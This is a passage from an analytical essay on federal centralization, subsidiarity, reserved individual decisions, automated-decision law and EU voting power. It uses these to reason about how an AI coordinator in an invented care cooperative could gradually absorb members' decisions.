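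Switzerland and India also have several languages, but neither followed Canada's path, so language alone does not explain it. The difference seems to be whether people regard their province, canton or state as their main political community. Switzerland and India each developed a common national identity. Canadians, like people elsewhere, wanted more from government in the twentieth century, but a Quebecer who wanted a better pension could look to the provincial government for it.

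Having few units did not help Australia's states resist centralization, but it probably helped provinces that already wanted to resist. Some safeguards may work only if the public cares about using them, although we can't tell from one country which of its several advantages were necessary.

Canada's provinces also kept their powers at some risk to the country. Quebecers' attachment to their province protected it from the central government, but it also came close to ending the union. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point, and *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) still called the federation's stability precarious.

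### When the form of government itself changes

The six countries have all been democracies continuously since founding their present federations. In the follow-up *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2023) examined five federations that have alternated between democracy and authoritarian rule: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. They scored each one for every year up to 2020 and added measures of whether each unit could choose its own constitution, whether its citizens elected its government, and how far the centre manipulated those elections.

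All five became more centralized in policy over their whole history. The average loss in law-making ranged from 2.38 points in Argentina to 0.36 in Pakistan. Unlike most of the first six, they went through clear cycles, and all five became less centralized in policy between 1970 and 2020, which shows that centralization can be reversed.

Changes of regime had the largest effect of any factor, above all on whether the units could govern themselves. Most authoritarian rulers abolished elected state or provincial governments, so the score for self-government often fell from 7 to 1 in one step and returned to 7 when democracy did. In the first study, by contrast, most changes were small. The effect on policy was weaker and sometimes surprising. The regime that ruled Argentina from 1955 to 1957 gave policy powers back to the provinces to undo Juan Perón's interventionist programme. In Brazil,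 Mexico and Nigeria, rulers who believed in state-led economic development tended to centralize whether or not they were elected, while free-market governments more often handed tasks back to the states.

A province can hold wide legal powers while the centre influences who gets to use them, as happened in Pakistan. A 2010 constitutional amendment, which parties with strong regional support helped bring about, returned many powers to the provinces. By 2020 they had more law-making power than the units of any continuously democratic federation except Canada, according to the Centre on Constitutional Change's *Federalism and Regime Change* (2024). But the centre still manipulated provincial elections to a significant degree.

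The follow-up also qualifies the lesson from Canada, where Quebec's threat to leave seems to have protected the provinces' powers. When Biafra tried to leave Nigeria in 1967 and Bangladesh left Pakistan in 1971, the wars that followed strengthened the centre instead. Dardanelli and colleagues suggest that violence explains the difference, because a secession threat that leads to war is also a security crisis.

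### Do parties hold the centre back?

The political scientist William Riker offered a different explanation of why some centres grow stronger than others. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H*, he held that the American constitution contained strong centralizing forces from the start and that political parties were the only check on them. Parties act as a check when national politicians need a state party's support to win office, because taking power from that state is then dangerous for them. But if national leaders control the party at both levels, state politicians who want promotion have reason to go along with whatever the centre proposes.

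Some evidence fits this party-based explanation. *Testing Riker's party-based theory of federalism* (2004), a study of Argentina, links changes in which parties held national office to steep increases in the provinces' share of federal funds. It concludes that parties decisively influence how money is divided. *A tale of conflicting principals* (2025) applies similar reasoning inside parties, and explains centralization by the incentives of legislators who answer to whoever selects them as candidates.

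The De/Centralisation Dataset gives Riker's theory only limited support. Australia and Canada fit the theory. Australia has a highly nationalized party system, in which the same parties compete across the whole country, and it centralized heavily. Canada, whose party system is less nationalized, did not. But Switzerland and the United States also centralized heavily, even though their parties were less nationalized than Australia's. In India, national parties declined steeply, but the states did not gain a corresponding amount of power.

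Cause and effect may also run the other way, with centralization helping to nationalize the party system. Chhibber and Kollman (1998), in *Party Aggregation and the Number of Parties in India and the United States*, found that centralization can influence how many national parties a country has. In both countries about two parties competed in a typical local district, while the number of national parties rose and fell. A plausible reason is that local politicians have little need for a national party while the decisions they care about are made locally. They have to join forces with politicians elsewhere once those decisions move to the capital.

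The test of Riker was also rough, because no long-run data on party nationalization existed and the researchers estimated it by judgement. A party can also compete everywhere and still leave its state branches free to choose their own candidates, and that freedom matters more for the argument about careers. Filippov and colleagues therefore treat party systems, and the election laws that shape them, as part of what a federation's designers have to get right. They argue that written protections are mere "parchment barriers" unless there are politicians who gain from upholding them.

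### Why some federations break up

Federations can also fail when the centre loses control and the union breaks up. In *Divided We Stand*, Hale (2004) studied why this happens in federations where at least one region belongs to a particular ethnic group. He concluded that the greatest danger comes from a single dominant region, which he defined as an ethnic region with more than half of the country's population, or with a share at least 20 percentage points larger than that of the next region. Yugoslavia met the second criterion because Serbia had 42% of the population and Croatia, the second largest republic, had 20%.

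The definition of collapse is also strict. The centre must lose more than half of its ethnic minority regions, or a civil war must suspend normal government across the country, and either must last at least a year. A single region's departure does not count unless it was the only minority region.

Hale found 27 such federations since the Second World War, including a few borderline cases. Seven of the 14 with a dominant region collapsed: the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia, Nigeria's First Republic, Pakistan in 1971, and two short-lived unions involving Senegal. None of the 13 others collapsed. Of the seven survivors with a dominant region, three gave up their ethnic federalism, and the other four had existed for little more than a decade when Hale wrote.

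A dominant region is dangerous to a federation for three reasons. Its government represents so many people that it can rival the centre and claim to speak better for the nation. Smaller regions have reason to doubt the centre's promises, because the dominant region may be able to force the centre to break them. The dominant region also already has borders and institutions, which makes it easy for its people to imagine a country without the other regions.

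### The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia

All three dangers appeared in the Soviet Union, where one of the fifteen republics, the Russian Republic, contained more than half the population. In June 1990 the Russian Republic's parliament declared sovereignty, placed its own laws above Soviet law and claimed the Soviet property on its territory. It then told the managers of local state bank branches that it would recognise them as the branches' owners if they registered with a new Russian central bank. This effectively destroyed the Soviet state banking system and much of the centre's control over money.

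In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners attempted a coup to stop the union from breaking up. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian Republic's elected leader, defeated it with the republic's own resources and then began to take over central institutions. The smaller republics now had to consider what protection a union run by Russia would give them. Ukraine voted for independence in December, and Yeltsin joined the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus in dissolving the Soviet Union. He had hoped to keep some kind of union with Ukraine, so the case shows that a dominant region can destroy a federation without intending to.

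The new Russian Federation inherited many of the same problems, and many experts expected it to break up as well. It had 31 ethnic minority regions, one of which, Chechnya, fought a war to leave. But the mainly Russian areas were divided into 57 territories. Their leaders complained about Moscow much as Yeltsin had complained about the Soviet centre, and a few declared sovereignty, but none could speak for all Russians. Moscow bought off some regions with money or special treaties and punished others, and the federation held together.

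The disputes in Czechoslovakia were mild, and Filippov and colleagues note that some federations with worse conflicts have survived. The country had only two republics, and the Czech one was much larger. Between 1990 and 1992 the federal finance minister, Václav Klaus, cut subsidies to Slovakia in reforms that many people thought mainly benefited the Czechs. Klaus then became leader of the Czech Republic and refused to compromise with the Slovak government. The leaders of the two republics arranged a peaceful separation, although majorities of both Czechs and Slovaks preferred to keep the federation. Stronger component governments therefore do not always give their citizens more say.

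### What holding together costs the units

Hale's pattern is a correlation across a small number of very different countries. Half of the federations with a dominant region did not collapse, and three of the seven collapses came during the chaotic transition from communism. Hale says that a dominant region makes a federation more vulnerable to a crisis, not that it is enough to cause collapse. Belgium and Tanzania, for example, have a dominant region but also elaborate arrangements for sharing power between groups.

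Later events broadly fit the theory, with one serious qualification. Serbia and Montenegro, one of the surviving federations with a dominant region, split up in 2006. Ethiopia, which has no dominant region, suffered a devastating war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022. This was not a collapse by Hale's definition, because normal government continued in most of the country, but that distinction can have meant very little to the people of Tigray.

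Ethnic federations have a better overall record than the famous failures suggest. *Ethnofederalism* (Anderson 2014) reviewed those since 1945 and found that they had succeeded more often than not. By Hale's count, 20 of the 27 states survived. But both counts measure whether the state held together, and a federation can hold together because its units have become too weak to challenge the centre.

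Nigeria shows how closely the two outcomes are connected. In its First Republic, the Northern Region had about 55% of the population, and other regions feared its dominance. After a coup and on the eve of civil war, the military ruler Yakubu Gowon divided the four regions into twelve states, and later governments increased the number to today's 36. Nigeria has not collapsed again, and Hale counts the reform as a success. The follow-up to the De/Centralisation Dataset finds that Nigeria centralized most steeply during the early period of military rule, when it had first twelve and then nineteen states.

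Russia also centralized. The divisions that stopped its regions from uniting against Moscow in the 1990s also left them poorly placed to resist when Moscow abolished the direct election of regional governors at the end of 2004. Direct elections did not return until 2012. Splitting a dominant unit protects the smaller units from it, but also makes it easier for the centre to manage all of them one at a time.

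### Which pressures a human-AI collective shares

Integration is the cause of centralization in federations that has the closest counterpart in human-AI collectives. In the invented care cooperative, moving one visit changes the driving time of everyone on that route. Each choice a carer makes alone therefore burdens others, and the burden grows as the coordinator packs the schedule more tightly. This strengthens the case for central control, which is often sound. In federations, such pressures took decades to act through public opinion and elections, but an AI coordinator could calculate the gain from a new rule and propose it to the members on the same day.

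The demand for uniform service also carries over. If clients in one village get longer visits than clients in the next, some of them will complain, and so will carers who get more than their share of weekend shifts. The simplest remedy is for the coordinator to apply one rule to everybody. As with welfare in the twentieth century, much of the pressure to centralize would come from the members themselves, who reasonably want fairness.

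Small steps are probably even easier in software than in law. Swiss voters approved one transfer of power at a time, which is a real precedent for the legislatures imagined in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. The cooperative might first let the coordinator set the order of visits, then swap carers, and then choose which new clients to accept. Each rule could pass easily and leave most of the job untouched. After ten years the carers would be like the units of an administrative federation, making every visit but deciding very little about any of them. Voting on each step separately would not reveal this, but a regular count of who decides what, like the scores Dardanelli and colleagues gave to federations, could.

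The forces that held back centralization in federations are harder to find in human-AI collectives. Many Canadians identified with their province, and in Quebec a language and institutions kept this identity alive. Most people value their independence, but valuing it privately does not organise others to defend it. A profession may be the closest equivalent to a province. Carers who share training, standards and an association could insist together that some judgements belong to carers, but platform drivers who rarely meet would find this much harder. The check Riker saw in political parties is also mostly missing. The cooperative's elected board needs the members' support to stay in office, but the engineers at the company that supplies the coordinator do not need it to keep their jobs.

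A Soviet-style breakup is also less likely, because it requires a unit that can do the centre's job. The Russian Republic had a parliament, a large territory and soon a central bank. No single person has anything comparable. A group of carers who wanted to separate would need the client records and someone who still knew how to plan the routes. Without these, a collective might hold together for decades only because none of its members could manage alone.

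## Decisions reserved to the individual

The most direct way to protect a member of a union is to agree in advance which matters that member settles alone. If the cooperative's rules had left each long-standing pairing to the carer and the client, the coordinator could not have moved Ines's client, however her assistant voted. Federal constitutions have reserved decisions in this way for more than two centuries. Their history also shows how a reserved decision can lose its force without anyone repealing the rule that protects it.

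### How constitutions divide decisions

Most federal constitutions start with lists of powers. The American one lists what Congress may do and leaves the rest, known as residual powers, to the states or the people. Canada's has a list for each level of government and gives the residual powers to the federal government. India's has three lists, including one of "concurrent" subjects on which both levels may make laws. Residual powers seem valuable because they cover matters that nobody foresaw, although leaving them to the states or cantons did not stop Australia, Switzerland and the United States from centralizing.

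When both levels of government make laws on the same matter, the central law usually wins, as long as it falls within the central government's powers. In the United States, this is called preemption. Congress can override state laws expressly, or a court can find that it did so by implication, because nobody could obey both laws or because the federal rules are so complete that they leave no room for others. Some central laws only set a minimum. For example, a state may require higher pay than the federal minimum wage. But federal fuel-economy law bars states from setting any fuel-economy standards of their own.

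Subsidiarity works case by case. In fields that the European Union shares with its member states, the EU treaties let it act only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough and the Union could do better because of the scale or effects involved. National parliaments can object that a proposal fails this test, but their objections do not bind the European Commission, which drafts EU laws.

### One farmer's wheat

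The US Constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce "among the several states". Until the late 1930s the Supreme Court often treated farming, mining and manufacturing as local activities outside this power. The case of Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, shows how that changed.

In 1938 Congress introduced quotas to hold up the price of wheat. A farmer named Filburn was allotted 11.1 acres for the 1941 crop but sowed 23, and the government fined him $117.11. He used much of his wheat on the farm, for feed, flour and seed, and argued that wheat that never left the farm was not interstate commerce. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It reasoned that a farmer who feeds animals with home-grown wheat buys less on the market. One farm does not noticeably affect the national price, but all such farms together do, so the Court held that Congress could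 regulate each of them.

A limited power had become close to a general one without any change to the constitution's text, because almost any activity affects trade if one adds up everyone who does it. For more than half a century after 1937, the Court struck down no federal law on private conduct for exceeding the commerce power. It did so in 1995, when the government defended a ban on guns near schools by arguing that guns lead to crime and worse education, which harm the economy. Five of the nine justices replied that by this reasoning they could hardly name anything that Congress could not regulate. Congress then passed the ban again, limited to guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce, which covers nearly all of them. In 2005 the Court applied the wheat argument to patients who grew cannabis at home for medical use, which California allowed.

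The argument is hard to resist because it is usually correct. Filburn's choice did affect other farmers, if only slightly. A list that reserves only decisions affecting nobody else will therefore shrink as people become more closely connected and as the centre gets better at measuring those connections.

### The dispute over state AI laws

The same reasoning appears in the current American dispute over who may regulate AI. Developers sell the same model in every state, so one state's rule can change the product for people everywhere. Supporters of a federal override conclude that the country needs a single standard. Opponents answer that Congress has not written adequate protections, so an override would remove state rules and put little in their place.

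For a year, the main attempts to override state AI laws came from the executive branch (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

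The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Its case against the order is strong because instructions to federal officials don't by themselves cancel a state law. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law with binding rules if Congress has authorized it, but a policy statement has less legal force.

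Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original 2024 act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado's politicians had been reconsidering the act for some time. Still, lawsuits and the threat of losing grants may deter a state from using a power it legally holds.

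Congress has come closer to protecting the states' role during 2026. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate those who deploy or use AI, and could still protect minors. On 19 November Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would let more protective state laws stand.

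At the start of December 2026 Congress had enacted neither version, and the question was about to be left to the next House, which would have a Democratic majority. Under a floor, someone would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". If a state required stricter audits than the federal law but less public disclosure, a court would have to say whether that was more protection or less.

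### Subsidiarity under a more capable centre

Subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on the centre, which makes it look like a better defence, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that its efficiency test favours a more capable AI, and that only the value of self-government counts against giving such an AI the decision. In the cooperative, a coordinator with every client's records, every carer's location and live traffic data would pass the efficiency test on scheduling, and probably on much else, so decisions would move up to it one by one.

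An emergency could make a mandate grow faster. If floods closed half the roads, a coordinator that rearranged every visit overnight would exceed its mandate, and if the new schedule worked, the members would probably approve it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* recommends settling emergency powers before an emergency. A mandate can also grow less visibly. Where members keep voting to hand over more authority, the paper proposes limits that a legislature cannot easily amend, and where fields overlap, it proposes an independent body to rule on the boundaries.

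Self-government has value even when someone else's decision would produce a better result. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to give orders. The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar line in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime but did not let that estimate determine the sentence. The distinction between advising and deciding holds as long as judges can still reach their own view.

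Self-government also has a weakness as a reason for reserving decisions, because it doesn't establish how much worse the results can acceptably be. A carer may reasonably choose a longer drive to keep a familiar client, but not a route that makes a diabetic client's insulin late. The case for protecting a decision is therefore strongest when any worse results fall mainly on the person who decides, or on people who have agreed to accept them.

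### Two readers and one book

Even if everyone agrees on which decisions to reserve to the individual, protecting those decisions can conflict with what people unanimously want, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970).

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would least like it to go unread.

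| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Now give each of them one protected choice. Prude decides between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", and so ranks "nobody" higher for society. Lewd decides between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", and ranks "Lewd" higher. Finally, both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so a rule that respects unanimous preferences has to rank them in that order as well. With P, L and N for the three options, and > for "is socially better than", the result is a circle:

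P > L (both agree), L > N (Lewd's right), N > P (Prude's right)

Whichever option society chooses, the rule ranks another one above it. Sen's theorem is that no rule can do all three of these things for every possible set of preferences: respect unanimous preferences, choose an option that no other option beats, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. The three conflict only for some sets of preferences. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, the rule could satisfy both.

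An AI that maximizes members' stated preferences has to break the circle by picking one option. Suppose it gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. "Prude reads" gets three points, "nobody reads" gets two and "Lewd reads" gets one, so the AI hands the book to Prude, who does not want to read it. This scoring gives Lewd's wish about what Prude should read the same weight as Prude's own wish.

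Human committees usually hear only a few opinions about how other people should live, but AI assistants that talk with their users every day could collect thousands, such as opinions about which colleagues should work more weekends. One remedy is to ignore any preference about someone else's protected decision. This works for a choice of which novel to read, but it is harder for a schedule, because someone who wants a colleague to work on Sunday may really want that day off themselves.

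### Rights as permitted actions

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Sen's description of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people exercise their rights first, which rules out some outcomes, and that any collective choice is made among those that remain. In his view, a right does not itself rank outcomes for society. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed this into a formal account in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992). On their account, a right is a set of actions that a person may take, and the outcome depends on everyone's actions together.

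In one of their examples, a man wants his shirt to match a colleague's but has to dress without knowing what the colleague will wear. He puts on blue, the colleague arrives in white, and he wishes he had chosen white. By Sen's definition, society has failed to respect his preference about his own shirt, but most people would say he exercised his right fully and guessed wrong.

If a coordinator treats a right as a weight in its calculation, a large enough total of other people's preferences can outweigh it. If the right is instead an action permitted to the person, the coordinator has no command for making that choice, so it has to wait for the person to choose and then plan around the result.

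This approach does not remove the conflict Sen found. When each reader acts alone, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer the reverse. Respect for rights can therefore leave everyone less satisfied, by their own account, than an optimizer would. The two could make a contract for Prude to read the book and Lewd to leave it alone. Sen doubted this was much of a solution, since somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading. Monitoring software makes such checks easy, so these contracts could become a practical way for people to trade away protected decisions.

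A permission is also worth little if somebody else controls the options. If a coordinator offers a carer only Sunday night shifts, the carer can still refuse any of them but has little control over when they work.

### Decisions that the law reserves to a human

European law already keeps some decisions from being left entirely to machines, but it usually reserves them to someone at the company or agency concerned rather than to the person affected.

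Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

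Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company whose clerk approves whatever the software recommends can claim that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by holding that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's driver dismissals was little more than symbolic.

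The largest test of Article 22 so far also involves Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000, after complaints from more than 170 French drivers. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and the authority found that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator that received the complaints, explains that these decisions counted as automated because no human took part in them. Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped it and has appealed against the fine, as the European Data Protection Board's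 *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider package in October. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

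The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives stronger protection to people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or make any other equally harmful decision. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the training and authority to overrule a decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The directive also presumes that workers are employees if the platform controls their work. It bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state and requires them to consult workers' representatives before changing their automated systems.

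A directive takes full effect only once each member state writes it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Unions fear that some other countries will use the opportunity to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

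No government voted against the directive, and only Germany abstained. In the blog essay *Zero for 27* (2026), Philipp Dunkel argues that late transposition lets any member state undo a shared decision by doing nothing. Delay protects a member state's freedom from the EU, but here it leaves drivers and couriers waiting for a right that their own governments agreed to give them.

### Whether human review changes outcomes

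The evidence on human review is thin, and most of it does not come from the new laws. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. This suggests that automated suspensions are often wrong and that some process can correct them. But the figures are self-reported and don't show how many of the other deactivated workers were also innocent, or whether a human reviewer would have prevented the mistakes.

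From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may have been right most of the time, but the override rate could also be this low if staff had no time to check the results.

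Review worked better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a risk-scoring tool to show staff some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and case records.

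These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that a reviewer needs information from outside the system and enough time to use it. The directive's rules on training and protection from punishment partly address these needs. Even a well-equipped reviewer may defer too readily to an AI's advice, and a legal requirement to form an independent opinion cannot ensure that the reviewer does so.

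### The cooperative's list

Neither law is likely to give Ines her client back. Losing one of several clients probably falls short of a "similarly significant" effect under Article 22. Even if the directive covered a cooperative of this kind, it is aimed at suspensions, dismissals and comparable harm. Ines would have a better case if the coordinator gradually cut her visits until she could not live on the pay. The cooperative has to protect smaller decisions itself.

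One possible rule is that the coordinator may not end a pairing that has lasted more than a year unless the carer or the client asks. The rule would apply however large the saving from ending the pairing. The man Ines visits could still ask for somebody else. Ines's assistant should not be able to waive the protection for her, because a general wish for shorter days is not a decision to give up a client of four years.

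The coordinator could then make the argument that defeated Filburn. Keeping this one client adds forty minutes to Ines's driving each day, which hardly matters to the cooperative. If all 300 members kept one such client, they would drive an extra 200 hours a day, and some people on the waiting list might get no care. The members should take this seriously, but they can limit the right without giving it up. They could let each carer protect two pairings, calculate the extra driving time once a year, and leave the coordinator free to plan everything else. A separate rule could let the coordinator send a substitute for up to two weeks during illness or a flood, after which the original pairing would resume automatically.

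For other matters, the cooperative could set a minimum that individual members can raise for themselves. For example, it could guarantee everyone a week's notice of changes and let members insist on two weeks if they accept fewer shifts. Members could also keep their views about their colleagues' protected pairings out of the coordinator's calculation.

All these protections would still be in the same rulebook as the rule that made Ines lose her client. The members can amend that rulebook by majority vote, and their assistants cast most of the votes.

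## Votes, vetoes and courts

Any rule that protects Ines's client will last only as long as a majority of the cooperative votes to keep it. States and provinces have the same worry about national majorities, so most federal constitutions give them a part in national decisions and let a court settle disputes over who may decide what.

### Second chambers and double majorities

Units usually take part in central law-making through a second chamber of parliament. Each American state has two senators, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many as California, with about 39 million. Under the constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. But senators do not speak for state governments. State legislatures chose them until 1913, when a constitutional amendment gave the choice to voters. A senator seeking re-election now often has more reason to win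 federal money for the state than to protect the state legislature's powers.

In Germany the state governments sit in the second chamber, the Bundesrat. Each has between three and six votes, depending on its population, and must cast them as a block. Many federal laws need the Bundesrat's approval, which gives the states real influence, but only as a group. A state that loses the vote still has to carry out the law. Over the decades the states gave up their separate control of many matters in exchange for a share in joint decisions, which strengthened state premiers and weakened state parliaments.

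*The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), by the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, argues that if a central decision needs the agreement of governments that benefit from the existing policy, that policy can survive long after it has stopped working well. By the early 2000s about half of Germany's federal laws needed the Bundesrat's consent, so an opposition that controlled it could stall much of the government's programme. A reform in 2006 reduced the number of such laws.

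A double majority requires the agreement of most voters and most units, such as states or cantons. In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported a proposal to make companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons voted against it. Changing Australia's constitution requires a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states. Australians have approved 8 of 45 proposals since 1901, and five of the failures had a national majority. A double majority protects small units from a few large ones but not from a change that most units want, and both countries centralized heavily anyway.

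### The price of unanimity

Under unanimity no member can be outvoted, but each can demand concessions in return for its consent. The European Union still needs unanimity for most decisions on tax and foreign policy, and for its long-term budget. In December 2023 Hungary alone blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine. It agreed seven weeks later, after intense pressure from the other members.

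Poland-Lithuania gave this power to individuals. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament and void everything the session had agreed. Great landowners and foreign governments could therefore block laws by bribing one deputy. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. Parliament abolished the veto in 1791, but neighbouring powers had already taken part of the country, and they divided up the rest by 1795.

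### Luxembourg's vote

Weighted voting is a compromise between unanimity and simple majorities, but a vote's weight can be a poor guide to its power. From 1958, ministers from the six founding states of the European Economic Community voted in its Council. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Under that rule, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other states all had even numbers of votes and so could never total exactly 11. Luxembourg had no power even though it had one vote for about 300,000 people, while West Germany had one for more than 13 million.

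Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. The other five weights are all even, so they can't add up to 11. Luxembourg's vote therefore couldn't change the outcome of any proposal.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. A voter is decisive if a coalition loses without that voter and wins once the voter joins. The index is the share of possible coalitions of the other voters for which this is true:

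Banzhaf index = (coalitions of the others that the voter turns from losing to winning) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here n is the number of voters. For each of the six states, the other five can form 2⁵ = 32 coalitions, including the empty one. West Germany is decisive when the others have 8 to 11 votes, which happens in ten of the 32. Belgium is decisive when they have 10 or 11, which happens in six.

| State | Votes | Coalitions in which it is decisive | Banzhaf index |
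|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 10 of 32 | 31.25% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 6 of 32 | 18.75% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 of 32 | 0% |

Luxembourg's influence cannot be judged from the vote weights alone. It still had a veto wherever the treaty required unanimity. Twelve votes were enough to pass a proposal from the European Commission, but other majority decisions also needed the agreement of at least four states. On those decisions, Luxembourg could be decisive by joining the three largest states, though this was the only such case among the 32 possible coalitions of the other five. When three more countries joined in 1973, the Council adopted new weights. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it could now be decisive on Commission proposals, because some coalitions of the other states had exactly 40 of the 41 votes needed.

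### Europe's yellow cards

The EU also lets national parliaments object to a proposal on subsidiarity grounds. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes, divided equally between its chambers if it has two. Within eight weeks of receiving a proposal, a parliament or chamber can send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why the proposal breaches subsidiarity. According to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), objections worth 18 of the 54 votes trigger a "yellow card", and 14 are enough for proposals on justice and security. The Commission must then review the proposal and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. A majority of the votes can trigger an "orange card" on most ordinary legislation. If the Commission still keeps the proposal, the EU's own legislators must consider the objection before going further and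 can reject the proposal on that ground.

National parliaments have shown three yellow cards and no orange card since the procedure began in 2009, as the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) records:

| Yellow card | Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to take collective action, such as strikes | The Commission withdrew it |
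| 2013 | A European public prosecutor | 20 member states went ahead without the others in 2017 |
| 2016 | Pay and conditions of workers posted abroad | No effect; the directive passed in 2018 |

Parliaments' objections have since fallen further below the threshold. They sent 84 reasoned opinions in 2013 and 14 in 2024, when no proposal drew objections worth more than six votes. IPEX, the platform parliaments use to exchange documents, recorded 18 reasoned opinions in 2025, with at most two on any one proposal. There had therefore still been only three yellow cards by the start of 2026.

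The small number of objections could mean that most proposals respect subsidiarity, or that parliaments rely on their own governments, which vote on EU laws in the Council. The European Parliament attributes it to the short deadline, the opacity of EU law-making and limited knowledge of how it works, rather than to lack of interest. A yellow card usually needs at least nine parliaments to reach the same objection within eight weeks, and each must spend time on a proposal the others may ignore. Many parliaments now prefer to comment on the substance of EU policy. They filed 377 such opinions through IPEX in 2025, about twenty for every formal objection.

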